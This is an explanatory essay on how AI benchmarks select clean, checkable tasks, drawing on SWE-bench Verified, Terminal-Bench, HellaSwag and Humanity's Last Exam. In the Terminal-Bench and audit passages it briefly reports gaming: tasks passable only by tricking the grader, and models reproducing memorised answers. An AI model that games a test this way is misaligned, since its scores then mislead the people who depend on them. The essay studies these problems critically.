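# Whether AI benchmarks are selected for tractability and so overstate general progress

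## The question and the terms it turns on

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models with each other and with those of a year earlier, companies quote the scores when they release a product, and forecasters extrapolate from trends in the scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques, points out that the European Union's AI Act also relies on benchmarks when it classifies the most capable general-purpose models.

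People who build benchmarks tend to prefer tasks that they can state completely and check easily, and much human work has neither property. If AI systems do better on the tasks that suit a benchmark than on the rest, scores will make AI look more broadly capable than it is. Scores may also exaggerate how fast AI is improving, but that is a separate issue, and people often confuse the two.

### Benchmarks, graders and saturation

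The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a groove that held the support for a levelling rod. In AI, a benchmark combines a dataset of problems with a metric, which turns a model's answers into a single number. GPQA, a well-known example, is a set of graduate-level science questions. Its makers had experts try each other's questions to make sure the chemistry problems were hard even for physicists.

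Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorts benchmark graders into three kinds: ordinary programs, language models acting as judges, and people. The first kind is the automated grader, and nearly all traditional benchmarks use one. It may compare an answer with a key or run software tests on code written by the model being tested. It costs almost nothing per answer and, unlike human graders, gives the same answer the same grade every time.

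A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by subtracting the fifth-best model's score from the best model's and dividing by the standard error of that difference (the gap one would expect from noise). If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is about 0.78, which the paper classes as high, when the two models are half a standard error apart, and about 0.02 when they are two standard errors apart. By this measure, nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks examined were saturated.

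Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the index. Top models can also cluster at a low score because they all fail the same hard problems, a pattern the authors call stagnation. When top scores level off, AI may therefore have solved the tasks or be stuck on them, and one has to check how high the scores are to know which.

### Clean and messy tasks

A clean task is fully specified and self-contained, and has an outcome that someone can check. An example is "Make this function return the right date in leap years", with the code attached and a test ready. A messy task has unclear goals, lacks context, involves other people, or has no ready way to check success. Most tasks fall somewhere between the two.

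How messy a task is depends little on its length or intellectual difficulty. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of ordinary emails, which are hard for an AI system only because it lacks the context. A reply to a message about a possible job takes a few minutes, but the system cannot write it without knowing whether its user wants the job and when they are free. A follow-up to an earlier conversation requires knowing what was said in it.

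Much of the cleaning happens before the model receives the task. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) compares writing an assessment from a curated dossier with writing one from an entire archive. The finished document may look the same, but with the dossier, somebody else has already decided what counts as evidence. When a benchmark supplies only the right files, its designers have already done part of the work.

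Grading can also make a score cover less than the task description suggests. Hua and colleagues describe a task from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, in which the model must write a script that uploads a table of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place. None compares the rows in the file with the original table, and scripts that Hua and colleagues had altered to upload wrong data passed all six. They read the test code for all 25 public tasks of this type and found that in 13 a model could corrupt the source data and still pass. One extra line of test code fixed the problem in the upload task, so careless test-writing is partly to blame.

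### Checkable is not the same as easy

Tasks selected for being checkable are not necessarily easy, because a task can be easy to check and hard to solve. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the standard examples. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but any user can quickly see whether it works. Other things are harder to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in five seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

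Some benchmark builders have sought tasks that are extremely hard but checkable. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model gets the documentation and a working copy that it can feed inputs to, and its version must reproduce the original's outputs exactly. In early runs, the best systems rebuilt a text-formatting program originally written in about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski, who led the work, guessed that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. Another Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of unsolved mathematical problems whose proposed solutions can be verified by a program.

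These benchmarks are hard, but they are still clean. MirrorCode is unusually clean because the existing program fully determines what the new one should do. A benchmark can therefore become much harder without becoming any less clean.

### Where the worry came from

The best-known early statement is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). The title borrows from a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum said to hold everything in the world, opens a door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues thought that benchmarks presented as measures of general ability also cover less than promised.

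Raji and colleagues' main examples were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a suite of English-language tests whose makers presented it as a measure of general language understanding. GLUE's makers informally surveyed colleagues, collected 30 proposals for tasks, and rejected those with licensing trouble, awkward formats or too little room for models to improve. They ended up with eight or nine tasks, chosen without a theory of what language understanding consists of. Raji and colleagues called the selected tasks "samples of convenience". They did not think a larger collection would help, because it would still be limited, and they wanted benchmarks to go back to testing specific, well-scoped tasks.

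This is a strong argument about breadth, but it contains very little about speed and predates the AI agents that now do long stretches of software work.

The puzzle was clearer by 2025, because models were doing very well on tests that sounded economically important, yet the economy had barely changed. Epoch AI suggested that year that benchmark builders had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Language-model researchers in 2016 mostly did not imagine their systems doing paid work, so they had little reason to spend money on realistic tests of it. They chose cheap, simple proxies that would be hard enough for the models they had, but these became too easy as models improved.

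On that account, the problem should fade as builders catch up. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) is less hopeful, because evaluators want to run a benchmark automatically, quickly and often, which restricts them to clean, close-ended tasks however much they spend. As a result, the field has mostly been "searching under the streetlight". If that is right, the bias comes from the purpose of benchmarks, and foresight alone will not remove it.

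Epoch's staff disagree about how much of this is due to the benchmarks themselves. Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, argues that a good score on self-contained science questions shows only that a model can answer such questions, and that people who expected more read too much into the score. Adamczewski partly agrees, but says that in 2020 he would have predicted far larger economic effects from models that could handle GPQA. He suspects that long, real tasks are inherently difficult to turn into benchmarks.

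### Four claims inside one thesis

"Benchmarks are selected for tractability and so overstate general progress" contains at least four claims:

1. Builders select tasks for tractability.
2. This selection creates a level gap, a difference between the benchmark score and success on the real work it stands for, at one moment.
3. It creates a trend gap, a difference between how fast the score rises and how fast success on the real work rises.
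4. AI progress is therefore less general than it looks.

The claim about selection has the most direct support. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to a US government catalogue of occupations. The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital by their estimate, so AI could plausibly attempt much of it, but it accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work accounts for 0.3%. Wang and colleagues infer from this pattern that builders favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify, which they call "methodological convenience". But programmers build most of these benchmarks, and AI companies have found paying customers in programming, so some of the skew might exist even if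 legal work were as easy to grade as code.

Selection alone does not produce a level gap. If AI handled messy tasks as well as clean ones, a benchmark made entirely of clean tasks would still measure its ability accurately. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent may fail a task because of a CAPTCHA or rate limit that a person could clear for it in seconds. Keeping benchmarks cheap can also lower scores as well as raise them, because an evaluator with hundreds of tasks to run cannot spend on each one the roughly $1,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent having an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store.

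A level gap need not produce a trend gap. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) makes this point with a "messiness tax" on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model's predicted success rate is one half. If the horizon on messy tasks is a fixed fraction c of the horizon on clean tasks, and the clean horizon doubles every six months, then the messy horizon does too. On a logarithmic chart the two lines are parallel, and the tax amounts to a delay. If c is one eighth, messy work trails clean work by three doublings, or 18 months. The post expresses certainty that the tax is large but doubt that it affects the slope.

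The main argument for a trend gap is about training. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that AI becomes good at a task in proportion to how easily its results can be verified, because each checked answer is also a training signal. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for, and that some platforms for testing models are also used to train them. Performance would then improve faster on clean tasks than on messy ones, at least for a while. It is unsettled how far skills carry over from clean tasks to messy ones. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on, but leaves open how far progress spreads to work that is harder to verify.

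Forecasts depend on which of these gaps exist. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which tries to date the arrival of AI that can replace the best programmers at an AI company, includes one model that accounts for the gap explicitly. The model estimates when AI will saturate a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to get from there to real work. That added time is constant if the gap is fixed, but it could become most of the forecast if the gap widens.

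The claim that benchmarks overstate general progress is the hardest to establish, because it requires AI to be worse, or slower to improve, across large areas of work that benchmarks leave out. A skewed sample of tasks cannot show this on its own, since AI might do just as well in the fields nobody has measured.

### The arithmetic of selection

All of this fits into a weighted average. Sort tasks into types, and let sᵢ be an AI system's success rate on type i. If type i makes up a share bᵢ of the benchmark and a share wᵢ of real work, then

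benchmark score = Σ bᵢsᵢ, and success on real work = Σ wᵢsᵢ.

The success rates are the same in both sums. Only the weights differ. With just two types, clean and messy, the level gap reduces to

level gap = (b_clean − w_clean) × (s_clean − s_messy),

or how far the benchmark over-represents clean tasks, times how much better AI is at them. If either factor is zero, the gap disappears.

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark is 90% clean tasks and 10% messy ones, while a line of work is 30% clean and 70% messy. The benchmark over-represents clean tasks by 60 percentage points, and this gap stays the same as AI improves in two steps.

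| | Success on clean tasks | Success on messy tasks | Benchmark score | Success on real work | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 10% | 37 | 19 | 18 |
| Middle | 90% | 40% | 85 | 55 | 30 |
| End | 95% | 70% | 92.5 | 77.5 | 15 |

In the first step the benchmark gains 48 points and the work gains 36, so the score overstates progress. In the second the benchmark gains only 7.5 points while the work gains 22.5, because performance on clean tasks has little room left to improve and performance on messy ones is catching up. Anyone judging by the score would conclude that AI had stalled while it was becoming useful for most of the job.

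The benchmark overstates success on the work at every date. Yet over the whole span the benchmark rises by 55.5 points and success on the work by 58.5, so comparing only the benchmark's start and end scores would slightly understate the pace of progress on the work. The same selection can produce a trend gap of either sign, depending on whether the difference between success on clean and messy tasks grows or shrinks over the period compared.

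The model counts every task equally, though an employer might weigh tasks by hours or value. It also treats tasks as separate, although real projects chain them together. At the middle date, a project with one clean step and one messy step would succeed only 36% of the time if the two were independent (0.9 × 0.4), which is lower than the success rate on either step alone. Finally, the model leaves out other kinds of selection. Some builders keep only the candidate tasks that current models fail, a practice called adversarial filtering, which lowers the starting score whatever the mix of clean and messy tasks.

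The larger difficulty is that nobody has a direct measure of how AI systems perform across real work. Researchers estimate it indirectly by asking the maintainers of a software project whether they would accept an AI system's pull request (a proposed change to the code), or by running trials to measure uplift, the change in a person's speed or output that comes from access to AI. Each method samples only certain work, done by certain people with one generation of tools. Studies of real work therefore share with benchmarks the problem of external validity, which is how far a result holds outside the conditions in which it was measured.

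## SWE-bench Verified: how tasks are picked for being checkable

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies adopted in 2024 as a standard measure of how well their models write software. Each task comes from a past repair to a real program. The model gets the unrepaired program and the written report that prompted the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem. An automated grader then runs the program's own tests. The builders published how many candidate tasks they discarded at each step, so readers can check whether they selected for tractability and what kinds of work they excluded.

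### One bug report, step by step

In SymPy, a Python library for algebra, a function called kernS turns typed text into a mathematical expression. A user found that it crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1) and reported the bug with a few lines of code that reproduced it. The fix, which became one of the 500 tasks, came with a test that gives the function the same input and checks that it returns the right expression.

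SWE-bench Verified comes from a larger benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built in *SWE-bench*. They collected pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. They chose popular projects partly because those tend to have more tests. They kept a pull request if the project's maintainers had merged (accepted) it, it resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and it changed a test file.

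Next they ran the tests for each change on the code before and after the repair. At least one test had to fail before the repair and pass after it. The kernS test did, because the old function crashed on it. Around half the candidates dropped out because some step of installing and running the old software failed. Jimenez and colleagues also discarded tasks whose tests call a function that the human repair had introduced, since a model can't predict what name the programmer chose. That rule probably affects new features most, since they tend to come with new functions.

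According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers then screened a random sample of 1,699 of the remaining tasks. Three developers rated each task separately, and a bad mark from any one of them removed it. They flagged 38.3% of tasks for a vague problem statement and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct repair. Counting other faults, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. The kernS report got the best possible mark for both its problem statement and its test, because the problem was clear and the test checked exactly the example in the report.

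| Stage | Tasks left | Work that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests from 12 popular Python projects | 93,139 | Private code, other languages, obscure projects |
| Merged, resolves an issue, changes a test file | 11,407 | Changes nobody filed a ticket for, untested changes, rejected proposals |
| Runs, and a test goes from failing to passing | 2,294 | Software that is hard to install, changes with no testable effect, many new features |
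| Random sample for human screening | 1,699 | No particular kind |
| Passes human screening | about 539 | Vague requests, repairs whose tests demand unstated details |
| Final set | 500 | Some tasks of under an hour |

Had OpenAI screened all 2,294 tasks, about 730 would have passed at the same rate, or one pull request in 128.

The step from 93,139 to 11,407 combines several conditions. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) applied similar filters to a much larger collection, 29.5 million pull requests across GitHub, and reports two of these conditions separately. About 29% of the pull requests came with tests, and fewer than one in ten of those also had a link to an issue. A written statement of the problem was therefore scarcer among tested changes than tests were among all the pull requests.

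Only 32,079 of the 29.5 million remained at the end, but much of that loss has nothing to do with messy work. The number fell from 583,809 to 41,349 at the stage where an AI agent had to get each project running. The agent had one attempt per project and succeeded for about a fifth of them.

Badertdinov and colleagues made up for the shortage of issues by having a language model write problem statements from finished code changes, which gave them more than 120,000 extra tasks. This turns work that nobody had specified into clean tasks, because the model writes the specification after seeing the solution. When they checked 509 of these statements, 23% revealed some detail of how to make the change.

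Badertdinov and colleagues made their collection of tasks mainly for training. Jimenez and colleagues had dropped the test requirement for their training data because their model learned by imitating human repairs. In reinforcement learning, which Badertdinov and colleagues credit with most recent gains in AI programming, the tests supply the reward, so every task needs them. Models then practise on tasks chosen with much the same filters as the benchmark. Wei's "verifier's law" could produce a trend gap in programming this way, though Badertdinov and colleagues did not train a model to find out how far such practice carries over to other work.

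### What kind of programming is left

The selected tasks are mostly small fixes. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 87% of the 500 are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% reorganise existing code. Screeners estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code could finish 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. These estimates may be low, since engineers recruited by METR took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks rated under 15 minutes. The human fixes are still short, averaging five changed lines in the quickest group and 14 in the next. Brand and Denain call the benchmark a "somewhat biased subset of real-world coding" and attribute much of the bias to the filters, because requiring a merged change with new tests favours small, isolated bugs.

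OpenAI's figures suggest that human screening removed long tasks more often than short ones. The screeners judged that 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks they examined, or about 377, would take more than an hour. Only 45 tasks of that length are in the final set, although OpenAI included as many as it could. So about 12% of the long tasks survived the screening, compared with 37% of the short ones. Long tasks aren't necessarily messy, but here length and messiness went together. A bigger job has more details that the issue report can leave open and more behaviour that the tests can check too strictly, so screening for clarity will remove many big jobs even if nobody intends it.

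The mix of projects also changed. Django, a framework for building websites, rose from 18% of the original pull requests to 37% of the 2,294 tasks and nearly half of the final 500. Flask, a smaller web framework, went from 2,434 pull requests to 11 tasks before human screening began.

The surviving repairs are small, and a benchmark that favours small, isolated fixes leans towards repairs that AI agents find easier. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) tried to predict which of 45,769 repair tasks an agent would solve from features such as the size of the codebase, the shape of the human repair and the wording of the request. Their predictions had an AUC of 0.863, meaning they would rank a solved task above an unsolved one about 86% of the time. The strongest predictors were how scattered the repair was and how large the codebase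 was.

The wording of the request mattered noticeably only for tasks of middling difficulty. This is at most weak evidence against the idea that benchmark tasks are easy because they are clearly specified, since every task in the study had tests and most tasks involved bugs that researchers had generated artificially. The study provides little evidence about what happens when nobody has decided what the program should do. It also used a single model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

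### The same rules elsewhere

Other benchmarks built from GitHub use almost the same filters. *SWE-rebench* (2025), a forerunner of the 29.5-million collection, requires tests so that repairs can be evaluated automatically. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) also requires tests, along with at least 10,000 lines of code and signs that a project is popular, such as more than 100 GitHub stars. These similarities may just reflect the spread of one research group's habits, so benchmarks with a different origin are better evidence that the pattern is general.

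SkillGenBench tests whether AI can read a code repository or a long manual and distil it into reusable instructions. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft the tasks and people review them. The reviewers kept 187 of 678 candidates (27.6%). A task had to state its inputs, outputs and constraints clearly, and its result had to be checkable with tests or well-defined metrics. Reviewers rejected tasks that needed "open-ended subjective judgment". They also rejected tasks that were too easy or leaked their answers, so the rejection rate overstates how many tasks were excluded for being hard to check.

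In another way, the rate understates the selection. One of the prompts for drafting tasks called for a single decision or computation, with an answer of no more than 15 values, and specifically ruled out compiling a full report. Many people compile reports from manuals and regulations for a living, but a task of that kind would not have reached the reviewers.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done by typing commands into a computer, relies on volunteers who submit tasks from their own jobs. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) describes what Terminal-Bench contributors look for. A program must be able to separate right answers from wrong ones almost without error, and the task description must be unambiguous. These requirements rule out a task like "Make this game more fun." Bercovich also wants each task to be one that a professional would recognise as part of the job, so Terminal-Bench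 aims for realism, but only in tasks that a program can check.

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines 555 submissions that the benchmark's reviewers closed without accepting. A language model assigned the reasons for rejection from the review threads. The most common was that the task was too easy, and others included vagueness and faulty graders. Checkability appears to have been a lesser concern than difficulty, but contributors presumably knew that reviewers would refuse subjective tasks and so wrote few of them.

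Sometimes checkability is part of the definition of a task. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, count a task as valid only if a program can check success, without "relying on subjective judgments", and if the instructions make the right outcome reachable. They work on simulated customer service, where an agent might have to change a flight booking. The grader checks the state of the database when the conversation ends. They acknowledge that this doesn't measure how efficiently the agent worked or how well it dealt with the customer.

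These are individual cases and may not be representative. For *Measuring what Matters*, a broader survey from 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Roughly a quarter of the benchmarks used tasks chosen at least partly because they were convenient to obtain. Convenience is broader than checkability (it includes reusing old exam questions, for instance), so the survey supports the general suspicion about how builders choose tasks more than it supports the specific claim about graders.

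### Vague tasks and guessing

Benchmark builders have a good reason to select checkable tasks, because a vague task with a strict grader measures guessing. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether they were missing something. The test for this task requires the program to issue a warning in the exact wording that the maintainers settled on in a discussion the model cannot see. Even a brilliant programmer would fail, so removing the task loses no information about programming ability.

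To tell when this has happened, Bercovich suggests adding the disputed information to the description and running the task again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was only testing whether the agent happened to know one fact. Bercovich complains that many submitted tasks are trivial once properly specified, and that some authors make a task "hard" by deleting words from the instructions until the AI fails.

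All of this is right for a test in which the model works alone and cannot ask questions. But an engineer given the scikit-learn report would ask the maintainers whether the behaviour was intended, and in the real case people did discuss and settle it. Finding out what to do was part of the job, and the benchmark doesn't test it. The remaining tasks can therefore be unrepresentative even if the screeners were right to remove this one.

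Some evidence suggests that tasks with vague requests can still be graded automatically, provided the agent has someone to ask. Keren and colleagues made their simulated customers vaguer and less cooperative and added misleading records to the database, but the grader still checked the final state. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 0.28 and 0.61, down from between 0.82 and 0.94 on an older version of the benchmark. The new tasks also required more varied combinations of tools, so vagueness explains only an unknown part of the drop. The simulated customers also knew what they wanted, and some real clients do not.

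With the best software around the model, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. If the 500 Verified tasks are typical of the 31.7% that passed the screening, GPT-4o must have solved only about 8% of the discarded tasks (0.317 × 33.2 + 0.683 × 8 ≈ 16), which is 25 percentage points lower than its score on the kept tasks.

It would be tempting to read those 25 points as the difference between success on clean and messy work, which is one of the two factors in the level gap. OpenAI reads them differently. It found that scores rose within each band of difficulty, most clearly among the easier tasks, and argued that the screening had removed impossible tasks and had not merely shifted the mix towards easy ones. I think OpenAI's finding does rule out the simplest version of the worry, in which

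 the benchmark simply got shorter tasks. But the bands were estimates of how long a repair would take once the engineer knew what to do. Removing vague tasks would raise the score within each band as well, whether they were impossible or merely required a conversation. The figures also cover a single model at a single date, so they cannot show whether the difference has since grown or shrunk.

### Faulty tests and OpenAI's audits

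Faulty graders can also make AI look worse than it is. By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the models or the tasks were limiting further gains. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

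In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details specific to one particular solution. One task asks for a diagram-drawing tool to take account of type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds). Its tests require a function named get_annotation, which isn't mentioned in the description. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks like this, but neither they nor the human screeners caught this one. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description didn't ask for. For example, one SymPy repair fixed three bugs, and the task describes only one of them while the tests cover all three.

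The faulty tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and failed all of these would score about 84%, barely above the best score at the time. Much of the apparent slowdown may therefore have occurred because models had already solved most of the fair tasks. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had checked 40 of the hardest tasks by hand and estimated that only 5 to 10% of the benchmark was faulty, which suggests these faults are easy to miss.

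Other errors push scores up. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required an option that the description did not call for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included roughly which version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each sometimes reproduced the original fix or the task's text. All three had evidently been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI concluded that higher scores now reflected exposure to the benchmark more than skill, stopped reporting them and urged other companies to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

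OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer tasks. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents, with a human making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and engineers in a separate review found 249. OpenAI estimates overall that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

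If models failed every broken task, no score could go much above 70%, so the 80.3% score means that models passed many of them. Some had tests so thin that an incomplete repair would pass, and the engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may have passed others from memory or by lucky guesses. Because errors can raise or lower the headline score, it is hard to tell whether it is too high or too low, even as a measure of the benchmark's own tasks. The score also doesn't show whether maintainers would accept the repairs that pass.

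Terminal-Bench has had similar trouble with hard tasks. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined 125 submitted tasks that no AI agent had solved honestly. Only 78 were plausible evidence of something AI could not do. Of the rest, 14 had a test that the task author's own solution failed, and eight went unsolved mainly because of the computing setup. Four could be passed only by tricking the grader, and 21 had too little evidence that a solution existed. Even for most of the 78, the only evidence that the task is solvable is one successful run of the task author's solution.

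OpenAI attributes the faults found in both of its audits to the source of the tasks. Pull requests record collaboration, often through long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, and the description, code and tests need not match as they must in a self-contained exam question. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch. These tasks should have fewer faulty tests, but they would also be cleaner than the ones they replace, because the developers would already have settled the questions that contributors and maintainers had to work out together.

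## Humanity's Last Exam and other tests built to be hard

OpenAI's screeners removed unclear tasks to create SWE-bench Verified. Many other benchmark builders use adversarial filtering, keeping only tasks that current AI models fail. This practice underlies the strongest objection to the idea that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. If a test contains only questions the best models got wrong, their low scores partly reflect how the builders chose the questions, and the models may be more capable than those scores suggest.

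Filtering can have a very large effect on scores. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) note in *Humanity's Last Exam* that leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular exam covering many academic subjects. They built another exam with similarly broad coverage but filtered the questions, and the best score on the full set was 8%.

### How a question got into the exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, offered $500,000 in prizes and collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. One question is how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. The answer is a single number, so grading a response only requires comparing it with the answer key.

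Contributors submitted each question with an answer and a written explanation. The submission site then tested the question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the answer was a number or short phrase, every model had to get it wrong. If the question was multiple choice, at most one model could get it right, to allow for lucky guesses. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by changing the number of choices.

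The site logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve these, and the best were chosen in a second round of review. The public exam has 2,500 questions. The organisers keep others private to check whether a model has merely memorised the public ones.

The reviewers also selected for checkability. They were told to give the lowest mark to questions of the form "Give a proof of..." or "Explain why...", which the organisers had no good way to grade, and to any question about what is ethical. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to turn frontier research into questions with one verifiable answer, and that researchers sometimes resorted to multiple choice and asked for the most plausible option. The exam therefore consists of the hardest questions from a pool already filtered for checkability.

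### HellaSwag and the comparison with people

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "adversarial filtering" in their paper on *SWAG*, a test in which a model reads about an event and picks the most likely continuation from four options. For example, a woman who sits down at a piano will probably set her fingers on the keys next. People scored 88%, and a new language model called BERT soon reached 86%.

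Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT did well on SWAG, a test of common sense, mostly by recognising the style of the wrong answers, which another language model had written. When they hid the opening of each question and showed BERT only the four endings, it still scored 74.8%. SWAG had made BERT look much better at common sense than it was, so they built a replacement with a stronger filter.

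HellaSwag took openings from video captions and how-to articles, each with its true continuation, and used a language model to write many wrong endings. The researchers trained BERT on part of the data to tell the machine-written endings from the human ones, then tested it on the rest. They replaced the wrong endings that BERT easily spotted, divided the data again, and repeated the process until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. People then removed any machine-written endings that sounded realistic. On the finished test, people scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%, where guessing would give 25%.

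People score twice as high as BERT here partly because the builders selected questions that people got right as well as ones that machines got wrong. On the video captions, the filter initially brought BERT down to 25.5%, but people scored only 60%. Zellers and colleagues then replaced the endings that people found realistic and kept the 25,000 captions on which people agreed most, which raised human accuracy to 94%.

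In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR write that benchmark builders often select tasks that "current models struggle with compared to humans", which biases the comparison between the two. They give HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples. The gap between human and AI scores on such a test results partly from how the tasks were selected.

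Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are even harder to compare with human ability. Somebody knew the answer to each question, but hardly anyone could answer questions on both hummingbird anatomy and the medieval pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. A score of 8% therefore shows how far a model falls short of the combined knowledge of nearly 1,000 specialists, a standard no individual meets.

### How filtering distorts the trend

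Filtering can also create the appearance of progress. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering each of 500 questions in a pool of 1,000, and a 10% chance on each of the other 500. In one run, it should get about 250 of the easier questions and 50 of the harder ones right, for a score of about 30%.

The builder keeps the 700 questions that the model failed, 250 from the easier half and 450 from the harder half, so the model's score on them is zero. If the same model answers them again, it should get 125 of the easier ones and 45 of the harder ones right, which is 170 out of 700, or 24%. The score rises without any improvement in the model because the filter kept many questions that the model had failed by chance.

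In general, if p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, its expected score on the second run is

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p),

with both sums taken over the original pool. This is zero only if the model's answers involve no luck, so that every p is either 0 or 1.

Now suppose a better model comes out, with a chance of success 10 percentage points higher on every question.

| | All 1,000 questions | The 700 kept questions |
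|---|---|---|
| Old model, filtering run | 30% | 0% |
| Old model, second run | 30% | 24% |
| Better model | 40% | 34% |

Someone who measures from the zero will see 34 points of progress, when the real gain was 10. Rerunning the old model first gives the right answer, at least in this simple case.

Phan and colleagues reran the old models on questions selected because those models had failed them. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. They attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress. The rebound was smaller than in the example, probably because several models had to fail each question before it was accepted. If the builder in the example kept only questions that the model failed four times in a row, the second-run score would fall from 24% to about 13%. Since o1's 8% already includes the rebound, the rebound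 cannot explain any later rise from 8%.

A new model might still have an unfair advantage if the filter selected for weaknesses specific to the older models, but there is little sign of this. DeepSeek-R1, which is roughly as strong as o1 and was not used in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, compared with 7.8% for o1. Filtering HellaSwag against BERT also made that test harder for every other model.

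Filtering can also hold scores down later, because it tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models fail another 150 because they are hard. The filter should keep all 50 faulty questions along with the 150 hard ones, so the error rate rises from 5% of submissions to 25% of the questions kept. Human review can catch many of these errors, but reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

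A later audit of the exam estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. Some of the key's answers to those questions may be right, but if all were wrong, a perfect model would score only about 85%. Filtering can therefore make progress look too fast at low scores and too slow at high scores.

### How the hard tests fared

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. Scores on the public leaderboard rose more slowly, and *Watson & Holmes*, a paper from February 2026, puts the top score there at about 38%. Later in 2026, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in independent testing, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions. By November the record was 74.2%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude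 Mythos 5.2* (2026).

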